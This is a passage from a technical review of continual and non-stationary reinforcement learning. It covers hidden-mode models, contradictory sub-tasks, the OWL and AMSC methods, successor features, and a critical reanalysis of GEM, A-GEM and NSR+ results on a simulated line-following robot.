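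where T is the number of steps. With a fixed budget, the average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as T grows, and doubling the budget raises the bound by only about 19%. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, though, the budget grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer promises any improvement per step.

The idea remains in use. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sums the changes from one episode to the next.

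### Change as a hidden variable

There is another way to describe all this, in which the rules never change. Khetarpal and colleagues show that a process with changing transitions and rewards is equivalent to a fixed process that the agent sees only in part. The trick is to make time part of the state:

ŝ = [s, t]

A taxi's trips can be slow at 8 a.m. and fast at noon. If the state is only the taxi's location, the effect of driving down a street changes during the day. Adding the time to the state lets one fixed rule cover both cases, but an agent that observes only the location then faces a partially observable process because it can't see the time.

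The conversion does not make the problem easier. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that an agent cannot explore time at will. A taxi agent can try 8 a.m. again the next day, but if t counts steps from the start of the agent's life, each value occurs only once.

The equivalence also means that whether an environment has shifted depends on what its state includes. The worn motors are a change of rules if the state leaves out their condition, but if the state includes it, running leads to worse states under a fixed rule. Wibowo and colleagues' definition and the division into sub-tasks therefore both depend on how the state is described.

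Several well-known models fall between these two descriptions. They assume the hidden variable has a simple structure, which makes it easier to infer.

The hidden-mode process is the closest to a sequence of sub-tasks. In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang assume that the environment is always in one of a few modes, each with its own transitions and rewards. Their example is a lift with a morning rush hour, an evening rush hour and a quiet mode. The controller can observe where people call the lift but not the mode, and its actions do not affect when the mode changes. The change is therefore passive, and a mode that lasts a while is a sub-task whose start and end are not signalled to the controller.

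Choi and colleagues turn this into a partially observable process by pairing each mode with each state. The probability of going from (mode m, state s) to (mode n, state s′) is the probability of switching from mode m to mode n, times the probability of going from s to s′ in mode m.

Using the hidden-mode structure leaves fewer transition probabilities to learn. In one test, a controller lets cars from the left or the right through a narrowed road. The problem has 8 states, 2 actions and 3 traffic modes. A hidden-mode model has 8² × 3 × 2 + 3² = 393 transition probabilities to estimate, while the general partially observable model has 3² × 8² × 2 = 1,152.

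On larger problems, with several hundred states, Choi and colleagues could still learn the hidden-mode model, but the general method did not finish in a reasonable time.

In a hidden-parameter process, the hidden variable is a number or a short list of numbers. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the examples of an agent swinging bats of different weights and lengths, or handling cups with different amounts of liquid. Each new bat's parameter values are drawn from a fixed distribution and stay the same throughout the swing. The agent knows when it has been handed a new bat, so it knows the boundaries between sub-tasks, but it isn't told which sub-task it is in. Khetarpal and colleagues class the driver as stationary, presumably because the distribution of bats never changes.

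Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also tested their model on a cart that has to balance a pole, and varied the pole's mass and length. Each new pole changes the transitions, so it is a shift by Wibowo and colleagues' definition. But the best policy stays the same, since the cart should still move left if the pole falls to the left. An environment can therefore shift without requiring the agent to learn new behaviour.

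In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) let the hidden parameter drift between episodes. It stays fixed within an episode, and its next value depends on the current one. If the agent could see the parameter, adding it to the state would give an ordinary, fully observable process. Each episode can have different rules, so episodes here are sub-tasks, unlike those in an unchanging environment. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) builds on both fixed and drifting hidden parameters.

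### Five shifts in one gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues tested whether it matters which component changes. Their environment is a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and it sees only the area around it. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), PPO and A2C for 400 episodes. A2C is an actor-critic method that, like PPO, learns only from fresh data. After episode 250, they changed one of the five components and let the agent keep learning. They ran each combination of algorithm and changed component five times and measured the success rate averaged over the latest 50 episodes.

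To summarise how well an agent copes, they combined several measurements into a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H_post) · (1 − Δ_rec) · (1 − Z_end)]

Z_end is the success rate at the end of training. Z_final starts from the average success rate after the shift, Z_post, and moves it part of the way towards the average over the 50 episodes before the shift, Z_pre:

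Z_final = Z_post − [(1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)] · (Z_post − Z_pre)

The denominator penalises slow recovery. T_rec is the number of episodes the agent needs to reach a success rate of 0.90 after its low point. It is 0 if no recovery was necessary and H_post (150) if the agent never reaches that rate. Δ_rec is the improvement from the low point to the end.

After the obstacles started to move, DQN's average values were Z_final = 0.844, Z_end = 0.912, T_rec = 91 and Δ_rec = 0.252. The numerator is √(0.844 × 0.912) ≈ 0.877 and the penalty is (91/150) × 0.748 × 0.088 ≈ 0.040, so the score is 0.877 / 1.040 ≈ 0.84. The published score, 0.837, differs slightly because it is the average of five separate scores.

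| Component | Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.449 | **0.716** | 0.569 |
| Observation | View shifted by one cell along both axes | 0.530 | 0.578 | **0.733** |
| Executed action | Network outputs rounded to fixed steps | 0.756 | 0.736 | **0.777** |
| Transition | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still | **0.837** | 0.446 | 0.386 |
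| Reward | Step, obstacle and goal rewards go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 | **0.657** | 0.605 | 0.544 |

No algorithm performs best in every row. Moving obstacles are the change that DQN handles best and PPO handles worst, while the shifted view lowers DQN's performance much more than PPO's.

Scores varied widely between runs, and several of the gaps, such as those for rounded outputs, are small compared with that variation. The changes also differ in strength, so the table cannot show which component's changes are hardest to adapt to in general.

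The score also depends on how well an agent performed before the shift. DQN had reached a success rate of about 0.96, A2C 0.81 and PPO 0.73, so A2C and PPO had to do better than before to count as recovered. DQN scored low for a new starting side and a shifted view despite this advantage.

DQN outperformed PPO by 0.45 with moving obstacles, but PPO outperformed DQN by 0.20 with the shifted view. A researcher who tested only one of these changes would have recommended the wrong algorithm for the other. Such partial testing seems to be common. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published studies by the components they changed, and none had changed the observation mechanism or the executed action, though the sorting was meant as an illustration and not a systematic review.

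## Shared and contradictory skills across sub-tasks

Some shifts, like a heavier pole on the balancing cart, leave the best behaviour unchanged, while others turn a correct action into a mistake. Predicting which will happen requires checking whether the agent meets the same observations in the sub-tasks before and after the shift and, if it does, whether the best action for those observations stays the same.

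### Disjoint, overlapping and contradictory

| Relation | Shared observations | Best action for them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | None | Does not apply | An agent learns Pong and then Montezuma's Revenge. |
| Overlapping | Some or all | The same | A robot vacuum that knows the ground floor starts to clean the upper floor too. |
| Contradictory | Some or all | Different for at least one | The charging dock moves from the left end of a hallway to the right end, and the robot can't see it from the middle. |

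Whether two sub-tasks require contradictory skills depends on what the agent can see. If the robot vacuum's camera showed the dock, the images before and after the dock moved would differ, and the robot could learn to drive towards the dock wherever it was. The skills contradict each other only because the camera doesn't show the dock, so the same view of the hallway requires a different turn after the move.

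Two contradictory sub-tasks can still share most of their skills. For example, after a robot's dock has moved, the robot should clean the kitchen exactly as before. A single view of the hallway is enough to make the two sub-tasks contradictory, but that view may matter very little or a great deal.

Contradictions can also arise when the transitions change but the rewards do not. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. If the agent nearly always moves where it intends to, the shortest path to the good exit is best, even though it runs past the bad one. If the agent often slips sideways, a longer, safer route is better. The best move from the same cell therefore depends on how often the agent slips.

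Disjoint sub-tasks can still affect one another through shared weights. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move three simulated bodies in turn: a one-legged hopper, a swimmer and a two-legged walker. Each body had its own input layer, but all three shared a hidden layer and an output head. The training method tried many random variations of the weights and moved towards those that scored well. The hopper's performance dropped sharply after the network trained on the other bodies, although no observation ever required two different actions.

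With replay added, forgetting mostly disappeared, and learning to control either legged body first helped with the swimmer. Learning the swimmer first helped little with the legged bodies or made them harder to learn. Classifying sub-tasks by their observations and best actions treats both orders alike, so it can't predict this difference. It determines whether one policy could be right in both sub-tasks, but not how easily a network will find that policy. The thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes the relationship between forgetting and sub-task similarity as an open problem, not yet quantified in reinforcement learning.

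### Virtual and real drift

Research on data streams makes a similar distinction using probability, where x is an input and y is its correct answer. In Cossu and colleagues' terms, virtual drift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, and introduces new inputs without changing the correct answers to earlier ones. Real drift changes P(y | x) for inputs the learner has already seen, so some old answers become wrong.

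They illustrate virtual and real drift with a robot that earns a reward of +10 for touching a certain object. In virtual drift, a different object appears that the robot should not touch. Touching the original object still earns +10, so the robot needs to learn about the new object without correcting what it already knows. In real drift, touching the original object brings a punishment, so the robot should now avoid it even though it sees exactly what it saw before.

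Moving to a disjoint or an overlapping sub-task is a virtual drift, and moving to a contradictory one is a real drift. Both can happen at once, for example if the new object appears on the same day as the punishment. Cossu and colleagues also describe a "zoom-in" virtual drift, in which the data concentrate on a region that was rare before. For example, a robot vacuum might have crossed the cellar only twice before having to work there every day. Its earlier guesses about the cellar aren't contradicted, but they were rough, and their errors now matter.

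All forgetting is a loss after a virtual drift, but Cossu and colleagues argue that some forgetting is desirable after a real drift, because an agent that holds on to its old answer will keep touching the object and being punished. Still, erasing the old answer is not ideal, because the first rule may come back. Cossu and colleagues also note that continual learning research rarely studies real drift, and Split MNIST, for example, contains none.

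The definitions come from classification, where "the answer" has one meaning. For an agent, it could mean the best action or the Q-value. If the reward for touching the object fell from +10 to +5, the robot should still touch it, so the change would not be real drift under Cossu and colleagues' criterion, which is about actions. A Q-network would still have to correct its output.

### One prediction for two answers

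Suppose the punishment in the robot example is −10, and that touching the object ends the episode, so that the target for the Q-value is simply the reward. A network with a single output for "touch" trains on a replay buffer that holds equal shares of data from before and after the change. It sees the same observation and the same action with the target +10 half the time and −10 the other half. If it predicts q, its average squared error is

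½ · (10 − q)² + ½ · (−10 − q)² = 100 + q²

The error is smallest at q = 0, so the network learns that touching the object is worth nothing, which is wrong by 10 in both sub-tasks. If the robot can earn 1 by ignoring the object, it will always do so. This is correct under the new rule but gives up most of the reward under the old one.

A larger network or longer training would not change this, because 0 is the best single prediction for these data. Different proportions would only produce a different compromise. If three quarters of the buffer came from the rewarding period, the prediction would be ¾ · 10 − ¼ · 10 = 5.

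Without replay, the network would train only on the new data and end up at −10. It would forget the old rule completely but behave correctly under the current one. So replay, which protects old skills when sub-tasks overlap, can make an agent worse at both sub-tasks when they contradict each other. Cossu and colleagues warn that replay and regularisation may never converge in this situation, because both push the network to satisfy old and new concepts at once.

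This gives a rough test for contradictions. If one network without a task identity can learn all the sub-tasks together about as well as separate networks learn them singly, the sub-tasks can't contradict each other much. The parking problems of Nolle and colleagues pass this test, since mixing the four kinds of space barely reduced their agents' performance.

### Interference and the OWL method

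*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) calls it interference when sub-tasks are incompatible for one model, whatever the training method. The term distinguishes this problem from forgetting, which a better training method might prevent.

They state the condition for two sub-tasks i and j. Both must have the same set of possible inputs X, and their targets Y must follow

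p_k(Y | X) = N(f_k(X), β⁻¹), with f_i ≠ f_j

The target in sub-task k is thus f_k(X) plus random noise of variance β⁻¹, and the two sub-tasks have different functions f. When their data are pooled, the targets for one input can form two separate peaks. Fitting by squared error assumes a single peak, so the prediction lands between them, like the 0 between +10 and −10. The condition that the functions differ is a little broader than "contradictory" as used here, because it concerns targets and not actions. If a shift doubled every reward, the functions would differ, but the best actions would stay the same.

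Kessler and colleagues first demonstrated interference without a reinforcement learning agent. They made 64 × 64 pixel pictures with one MNIST digit at the top left and another at the bottom right. They trained a network to name the top digit and then the bottom one, so the correct answer for each picture changed between sub-tasks. With one output head, the network almost entirely forgot how to name the top digit. Neither elastic weight consolidation nor a method that uses stored old examples to constrain new updates prevented this. With a separate head for each sub-task, the network could handle both.

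Kessler and colleagues argue that earlier experiments mostly did not reveal the problem because they used different games or simulated robots as sub-tasks. A screen from Pong looks different from another game's, so a single network can identify the task from the image.

The OWL method trains a multi-head network and uses elastic weight consolidation to protect the shared layers. It empties the replay buffer at each task boundary, so rewards from different sub-tasks never mix.

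The robot with the two rules would then have one head that predicts +10 for touching and another that predicts −10. This removes the conflict, but the robot still has to work out which head to use. OWL isn't told this at test time and can't tell from the observation, so it treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find a good one by playing them, and OWL treats each head as one of the machines.

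At every step, OWL draws a head at random according to a set of probabilities, takes the action that head prefers, and compares the outcome with what the head had predicted. A head whose predictions fit gets a high feedback value, l. If the probability of choosing head i is p(i), the update works on a running score ℓ(i):

ℓ(i) ← ℓ(i) + η · l / p(i), and p(i) is proportional to exp(ℓ(i))

Only the head that acted gets an update. Dividing by p(i) compensates for how rarely an unlikely head acts. In the maze experiments below, the step size η was 0.88. Suppose two heads each have a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5, and the one that acts gets feedback of 1. Its score rises to 0.88 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.76, and its probability to e^1.76 / (e^1.76 + 1), or about 85%.

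### What OWL achieved and what it costs

In a test that closely matches the arithmetic above, Kessler and colleagues rewarded an agent for holding a pendulum at +90° in one sub-task and at −90° in the other, switching between them every 20,000 steps. An agent with one network and a shared replay buffer learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, halfway between the two goals. OWL performed nearly as well as two agents trained separately, whether or not it was told which goal applied.

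The next experiment used small mazes in which the agent sees only a 7 × 7 part of the grid. Each maze has a wall with one opening, whose position varies between mazes. Two mazes can look identical at the start and still require the agent to go in different directions. After training on three such mazes in rotation, for three rounds of a million steps each, OWL solved 86% of its test episodes when the bandit had to choose the head, and all of them when OWL was told which maze it was in. The replay agent's median was 0%, but its results varied greatly, and some runs solved every episode.

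OWL did worse with five mazes. The table gives the median share of successful episodes over ten runs. In the second set, two of the five mazes also have a locked door.

| Method | Five mazes with one wall | Three with one wall, two with a locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with a single head | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told which maze it is in | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, head chosen by the bandit | 0.59 | 0.63 |
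| OWL without elastic weight consolidation, head chosen by the bandit | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A head and a permanent buffer for every maze | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row is the best measure of what remains to be solved. The method there uses separate heads, as OWL does, but keeps all the old data. Separate heads remove interference but do not reduce forgetting, so most of the gap between the two methods probably comes from forgetting in the shared layers.

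The bandit's contribution is less certain, because choosing a head at random at each step also worked well. Kessler and colleagues call the bandit's lead over random choice statistically significant for the mazes with one wall, but their test gave p = 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They found no significant difference in the other set of mazes. The agents also solved up to 40% of 100 unfamiliar mazes, around four times as many as the replay agent, but there the bandit was no better than random choice. None of the heads predicted the new mazes well, so the bandit had no useful signal for choosing among them.

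OWL has other costs:

- During training, it needs to know when one sub-task ends and which one comes next. Only at test time can it do without a task identity.
- It needs a new head for every sub-task, so the network keeps growing, though far more slowly than if each sub-task had a complete model of its own.
- The bandit compares prediction errors between heads. A head trained on rare rewards predicts small numbers and makes small errors, so the bandit may choose it too often.

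OWL keeps contradictory skills apart by learning each one separately, which is wasteful when most of a sub-task is familiar. If the robot has learned to reach an object, it should not have to relearn how to reach or avoid that object whenever the reward changes.

### Reusing skills when only the reward changes

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a way to do this for sub-tasks that have the same dynamics and different rewards. They describe each step by a short list of features, φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

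r = φ · w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. One of their examples is an animal that values water and food differently as its thirst and hunger change. If the features are "drinks" and "eats", the weights w are how much the animal currently wants to drink and to eat, and a new set of weights is a new sub-task.

A Q-value is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can be taken out of the sum:

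Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γ·φ₂·w + γ²·φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γ·φ₂ + γ²·φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The policy's successor features, ψ (psi), are the expected discounted amounts of drinking and eating that result if the agent takes action a and then follows that policy. An agent can learn ψ as it would learn Q-values, with features in place of rewards, without needing to know how much reward each feature brings.

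Suppose the animal has stored a water policy and a food policy, learned when it was only thirsty and only hungry. In its present state, the successor features are (0.9, 0.1) for the water policy and (0.2, 0.8) for the food policy. Now it is somewhat thirsty and very hungry, with weights of (0.5, 1):

- Water policy: 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.55
- Food policy: 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.9

The animal chooses to reuse the food policy without any practice under the new weights. It only has to learn w, which is an ordinary supervised problem of predicting rewards from features.

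At every step, the agent compares the value of each action under all its stored policies and takes the action with the highest value, a method Barreto and colleagues call generalised policy improvement. Near a pond, the water policy may give the highest value, so the animal can follow it for a while and then go on to the food. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as each stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the value estimates. It can be better than all of them if different policies are best in different places.

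They also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights. If the estimates are exact, the shortfall is at most

2 / (1 − γ) · φ_max · (distance from w to the nearest stored weights)

where φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature list. The food policy was learned for weights of (0, 1), which are 0.5 away from (0.5, 1). With γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1, the limit is 20 × 0.5 = 10. No policy could earn more than about 11.2 with these weights, so the guarantee is nearly empty here. It becomes useful only when the agent has already solved a very similar sub-task. At a distance of 0.05, the limit would be 1.

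Successor features also resolve the conflict between +10 and −10, provided the agent knows which weights apply. If the only feature is "touches the object", touching has a successor feature of 1 under both rules, so old and new data agree. Only the weight changes, from +10 to −10, so the agent has to relearn one number.

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea on an agent that crosses four rooms to reach a goal and can pick up three kinds of object on the way. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 sub-tasks. Its average return was more than twice that of an older method for reusing policies, which did about twice as well as plain Q-learning. In another test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8.

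The agent in the four rooms stored a new set of successor features at every change. To limit the number of sets, Barreto and colleagues suggest adding one only if the new weights are far enough from all the stored weights. Universal successor features later replaced the growing list with a single network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input.

### When the dynamics change as well

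This all assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Successor features sum over everything that will happen later, so stored ones reflect the old transitions. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the animal's path to the food. The food policy's true successor features might now be (0.2, 0), worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The stored ones are still (0.2, 0.8), worth 0.9, so the animal chooses the food policy and walks up to the tree, although the water policy would have earned 0.55.

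Experience corrects the error slowly. An agent that finds the tree learns at once that the last step is impossible, but its estimates for the start of the path change only after the correction has spread backwards, state by state. *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind, in which a barrier in a maze moved. Two methods that had learned multi-step predictions directly could not update their predictions for states that the change affected only indirectly. Two others had learned a model of single steps and computed the multi-step predictions from it, and these needed less experience to learn the changed maze than the original.

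*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) treats the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and combines them with new data. Nikulski and colleagues (2026) extend the idea by giving the dynamics their own weights. Each environment is then described by one set of weights for its rewards and another for its transitions, and the agent can look up a combination it has never encountered.

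The agent trained on four versions of the 3 × 4 grid, which combined two slip rates with two penalties per step, and was tested on 620 combinations. It chose the best move 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features trained on the same four versions. Both agents received the correct weights for each test, so the results don't measure how well they could estimate those weights.

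When only the reward changes, their guarantee requires just one similar stored policy. When the dynamics change, it requires every policy in the skill library to come from similar dynamics, because a policy whose value is overestimated can determine the action, as the food policy did.

### Choosing from a library of stored policies

Even when both rewards and dynamics may change, an agent can use an old policy as a starting point for further training. *A Simple Approach to Continual Learning by Transferring Skill Parameters* (Zentner, Julian and colleagues, 2021) does this with a simulated robot arm. For each new sub-task, the method copies a stored policy and trains the copy, so the original can't be forgotten. If the copy performs worse than a policy trained from scratch for 1.2 million fewer steps, the method drops it and tries another. This rule protects against bad choices of policy,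 but each one still uses training time.

*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza et al., 2026) presents AMSC, a method that tries to pick the right policies in advance. It uses one network whose weights never change. Each policy is a mask, computed from adjustable scores, that switches off some of the network's connections. When a sub-task ends, AMSC freezes its scores and adds them to a library. Because each sub-task has its own mask, contradictory policies can coexist.

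To choose among them, AMSC collects samples of states, actions and rewards from the new sub-task and condenses them into a list of numbers, which it compares with the lists from all earlier sub-tasks. If three earlier sub-tasks have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, AMSC rescales these to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40. The sparsemax function then turns the rescaled values into weights that add up to 1, setting weak candidates to exactly zero. The resulting weights are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.

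When AMSC selects two policies, the new mask gets a share of one third, and the two old masks get 0.43 and 0.24. Training adjusts only the new mask's scores. AMSC repeats the selection as more experience comes in.

Nath and colleagues tested AMSC on three sequences, with seven runs of each. CT28 has 28 sub-tasks in which the agent must navigate a branching tree to reach a rare reward, and MG16 has 16 maze sub-tasks. In both, the sub-tasks are grouped into families and get harder within each family, so later ones build on earlier ones. CW10 has ten sub-tasks for a robot arm. The table gives average performance during training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

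| Method | CT28 | MG16 | CW10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch each time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| OWL | 0.15 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Mask-BLC (learns how to mix all stored masks) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| MOSAIC (selects masks by a fixed similarity threshold and performance) | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| AMSC | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

AMSC forgot nothing because its masks are frozen. On CT28, a replay method scored slightly higher during training (0.96) but lost much of what it had learned. OWL did worse than starting from scratch on both sequences. These sequences are much longer than the ones Kessler and colleagues used, and agents benefit from building on specific earlier skills in their sub-tasks, which OWL has no mechanism to select during training.

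Most of the gain comes from the choice of policies. When Nath and colleagues kept the number and weights of the old masks but picked the masks at random, performance fell from 0.94 to 0.35 on CT28 and from 0.73 to 0.36 on MG16. They separately measured how much each stored policy helped with each later sub-task. The correlation between this benefit and the similarity score was 0.67 on CT28 and 0.48 on MG16, so similarity is a useful but unreliable guide. On MG16, AMSC regularly selected only 19 of the 47 pairings that would have helped.

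On the CW10 robot-arm tasks, AMSC beat training from scratch on average performance, but its forward transfer was negative, and Mask-BLC did better on both measures. By the ninth sub-task, old masks made up 78% of AMSC's mixture and 46% of Mask-BLC's. AMSC uses the same proportions in every layer, while Mask-BLC learns separate proportions for each layer. Nath and colleagues suspect that finding the relevant policies and deciding how to combine them are separate problems.

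AMSC rescales the similarities relative to one another, so it selects something even when nothing in the library is relevant. Nath and colleagues leave the question of when an agent should reuse nothing to future work. Contradictory sub-tasks could be a particular problem, since they may produce the same states and differ only in the rewards, which are a small part of each sample and often zero. AMSC also needs to know the task boundaries, as OWL does during training.

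## A worked case: a line-following robot on three tracks

OWL and AMSC were designed for reinforcement learning. In their line-following study, Bagus and Gepperth instead tried three methods from supervised continual learning on a Q-learning robot. They announced the task boundaries and used tracks that were meant not to conflict.

### The robot and its tracks

The robot is a simulated copy of the Pololu 3π, a two-wheeled machine that weighs 135 grams. Its camera points at the ground, so it does not show the track ahead. The reward is 0.5 when the line's left edge is in the middle of the image and falls to −0.5 at the border, with −1 for standing still or losing the line. Each action sets the speeds of the left and right wheels, in metres per second:

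| Direction | Left / right wheel speeds |
|---|---|
| Straight | 0 / 0, 0.05 / 0.05, 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Left | 0 / 0.05, 0 / 0.10, 0.05 / 0.10 |
| Right | 0.05 / 0, 0.10 / 0, 0.10 / 0.05 |

At five steps a second, the fastest straight action moves the robot 2 cm between consecutive images. Its sharpest turns, with one wheel at 0.10 and the other still, rotate it about 13 degrees in the same time. The reward does not depend on speed, so a robot that moves slowly along the middle of the line gets as much reward per step as one that moves quickly.

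Each track lasts 50,000 steps, or nearly three hours of simulated driving.

| Track | Shape | Skill it adds | Skills it reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight line | Keeping the line centred with small corrections | None |
| 2 | Straight stretches and left curves | Following a left curve | Driving straight, small corrections |
| 3 | Slalom with left and right curves | Following a right curve | Driving straight, small corrections, left curves |

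The group's public simulation code, *Intentional Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by the user Alexk1704, contains a note in favour of putting forward driving first, left turns second and right turns third.

The agent's actions reflect the overlap. On track 1, it mostly drove straight. After training on track 2, it turned left more often, and also right, probably to correct for oversteering in the curves.

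Bagus and Gepperth also used the boundaries to restart exploration. The share of random actions began at 100% on the first track, 50% on the second and 33% on the third, and fell towards 0.5% on each track.

### Five learners

The two baselines are the Q-table with 297 entries and a deep Q-network with experience replay. The replay buffer holds 10,000 or 30,000 steps and uses reservoir sampling, which gives every step so far the same chance of being in the buffer. So even at the end of track 2, only half of the buffer comes from that track.

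The other three learners use the same kind of network with buffers a tenth the size. Bagus and Gepperth picked methods that store only a few examples per sub-task, so that memory would not become a problem in longer sequences.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores examples from each sub-task. GEM uses these examples to check whether an update would damage earlier skills, but does not train on them directly.

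The check compares gradients. A network's loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient. GEM computes the gradient g for the new data and one gradient for the stored examples of each earlier sub-task. If the angle between g and an earlier gradient is more than 90 degrees, a step against g would increase the loss on that earlier sub-task. GEM then replaces g with the closest gradient that is at most 90 degrees from every earlier one.

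Finding that gradient means solving a small optimisation problem with one variable per earlier sub-task, and GEM must first compute all the earlier gradients. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, made this about 100 times faster. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, uses a single reference gradient g_ref, computed from a random sample of all the stored examples. It leaves g alone if g · g_ref is zero or positive. Otherwise it uses

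g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] · g_ref

Take a network with two weights, a new gradient g = (1, −1) and a reference g_ref = (0, 1). Then g · g_ref = −1 and g_ref · g_ref = 1, so

g̃ = (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0)

Plain training would decrease the first weight and increase the second. The loss on the stored examples doesn't depend on the first weight but rises with the second, so A-GEM keeps the first change and cancels the second.

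Averaging the stored gradients can hide a conflict with one track. Suppose the stored examples from tracks 1 and 2 have gradients (0, 2) and (0, −1), and the new gradient is (1, 1). A step against the new gradient would reduce the loss on track 1 but increase it on track 2. GEM checks each track separately, so it changes the gradient to (1, 0). A-GEM checks only the average, (0, 0.5), which doesn't conflict with the new gradient, so it leaves the gradient unchanged. Consistent with this, Chaudhry and colleagues found that GEM limits the worst loss on any one sub-task better, while A-GEM does better on average.

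Naive sample rehearsal plus (NSR+) is simpler. *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning* (Bagus and Gepperth, 2021) introduced it for image classification, with several rules for choosing what to store. The robot version keeps the steps with the largest prediction errors and mixes them with new data during training. Unlike GEM and A-GEM, it does not need the boundaries to fill its buffer.

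The argument for keeping the steps with the worst predictions is that tracks share many situations. A random sample would contain many steps from straight sections, whereas steps with large errors, such as those on curves, are more likely to be typical of a particular track. In Q-learning, though, a large error can also come from a wrong target, so NSR+ may store some steps only because their targets were wrong.

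### The scores

After each track, Bagus and Gepperth froze the policy, switched off random actions and measured the rewards it collected on that track. The table gives these scores for the best settings of each method, averaged over at least three runs.

| Method | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | −164.3 | −622.0 | 17.6 | −768.7 |
| Deep Q-network with replay | −57.1 | −257.0 | −55.2 | −369.2 |
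| GEM | 450.3 | −109.2 | 273.9 | 615.0 |
| A-GEM | 431.0 | −387.0 | 316.2 | 360.3 |
| NSR+ | 664.8 | −352.7 | 304.7 | 616.8 |

Each evaluation lasted 5,000 steps, so a perfect driver would have scored 2,500 on each track. The best result in the table, NSR+ on the straight line, is 27% of that. A robot that always kept the line's edge 25 pixels from the centre would score 0, so a negative score can result from sloppy driving as well as from losing the line.

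Bagus and Gepperth conclude that continual learning methods can improve reinforcement learning and outperform experience replay. They attribute this to better retention of knowledge and to the time a replay buffer needs to fill with steps from a new track. The total scores agree with the first part of the conclusion, but the scores for the separate tracks do not fit the explanation very well.

### Most of the lead predates the first shift

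On track 1 there is no earlier knowledge to retain and no environment shift to react to, yet all three methods are already far ahead of replay. Subtracting the replay scores from theirs gives the following leads, rounded:

| Method | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | +507 | +148 | +329 | +984 |
| A-GEM | +488 | −130 | +371 | +730 |
| NSR+ | +722 | −96 | +360 | +986 |

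Nearly three quarters of NSR+'s lead over replay comes from track 1, the straight line. On track 2, after the first shift, NSR+ and A-GEM did worse than replay, and only GEM did better. The leads on track 3 are substantial but smaller than those on track 1, so whatever helped before any shift could also explain the track 3 leads.

If the robot versions of GEM and A-GEM work like the published algorithms, their gradient checks cannot explain their results on track 1. GEM compares new gradients only with those of earlier sub-tasks, and A-GEM fills its memory when a sub-task ends. On track 1, both methods would therefore be ordinary deep Q-learning without replay, with no restriction on updates.

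GEM, A-GEM and NSR+ made three updates per step and the baselines made one, which comes to 150,000 updates per track against 50,000. But each update of the replay agent used 8 or 16 stored steps, while the others used single samples. Buffer sizes also differed by a factor of ten. With so many differences in training, the scores don't show the effect of any one of them.

It is unexpected that learning from single samples came out ahead. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing deep policy-gradient methods fail catastrophically when they train only on the most recent step. Those methods adjust a policy directly instead of using Q-learning, and line-following may be easier than the problems they were tested on because it rewards every step and has a short horizon. Still, the result is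 a reason to suspect that the replay baseline was poorly trained. Testing a deep Q-network without replay memory and a replay agent with three updates per step would have settled much of this.

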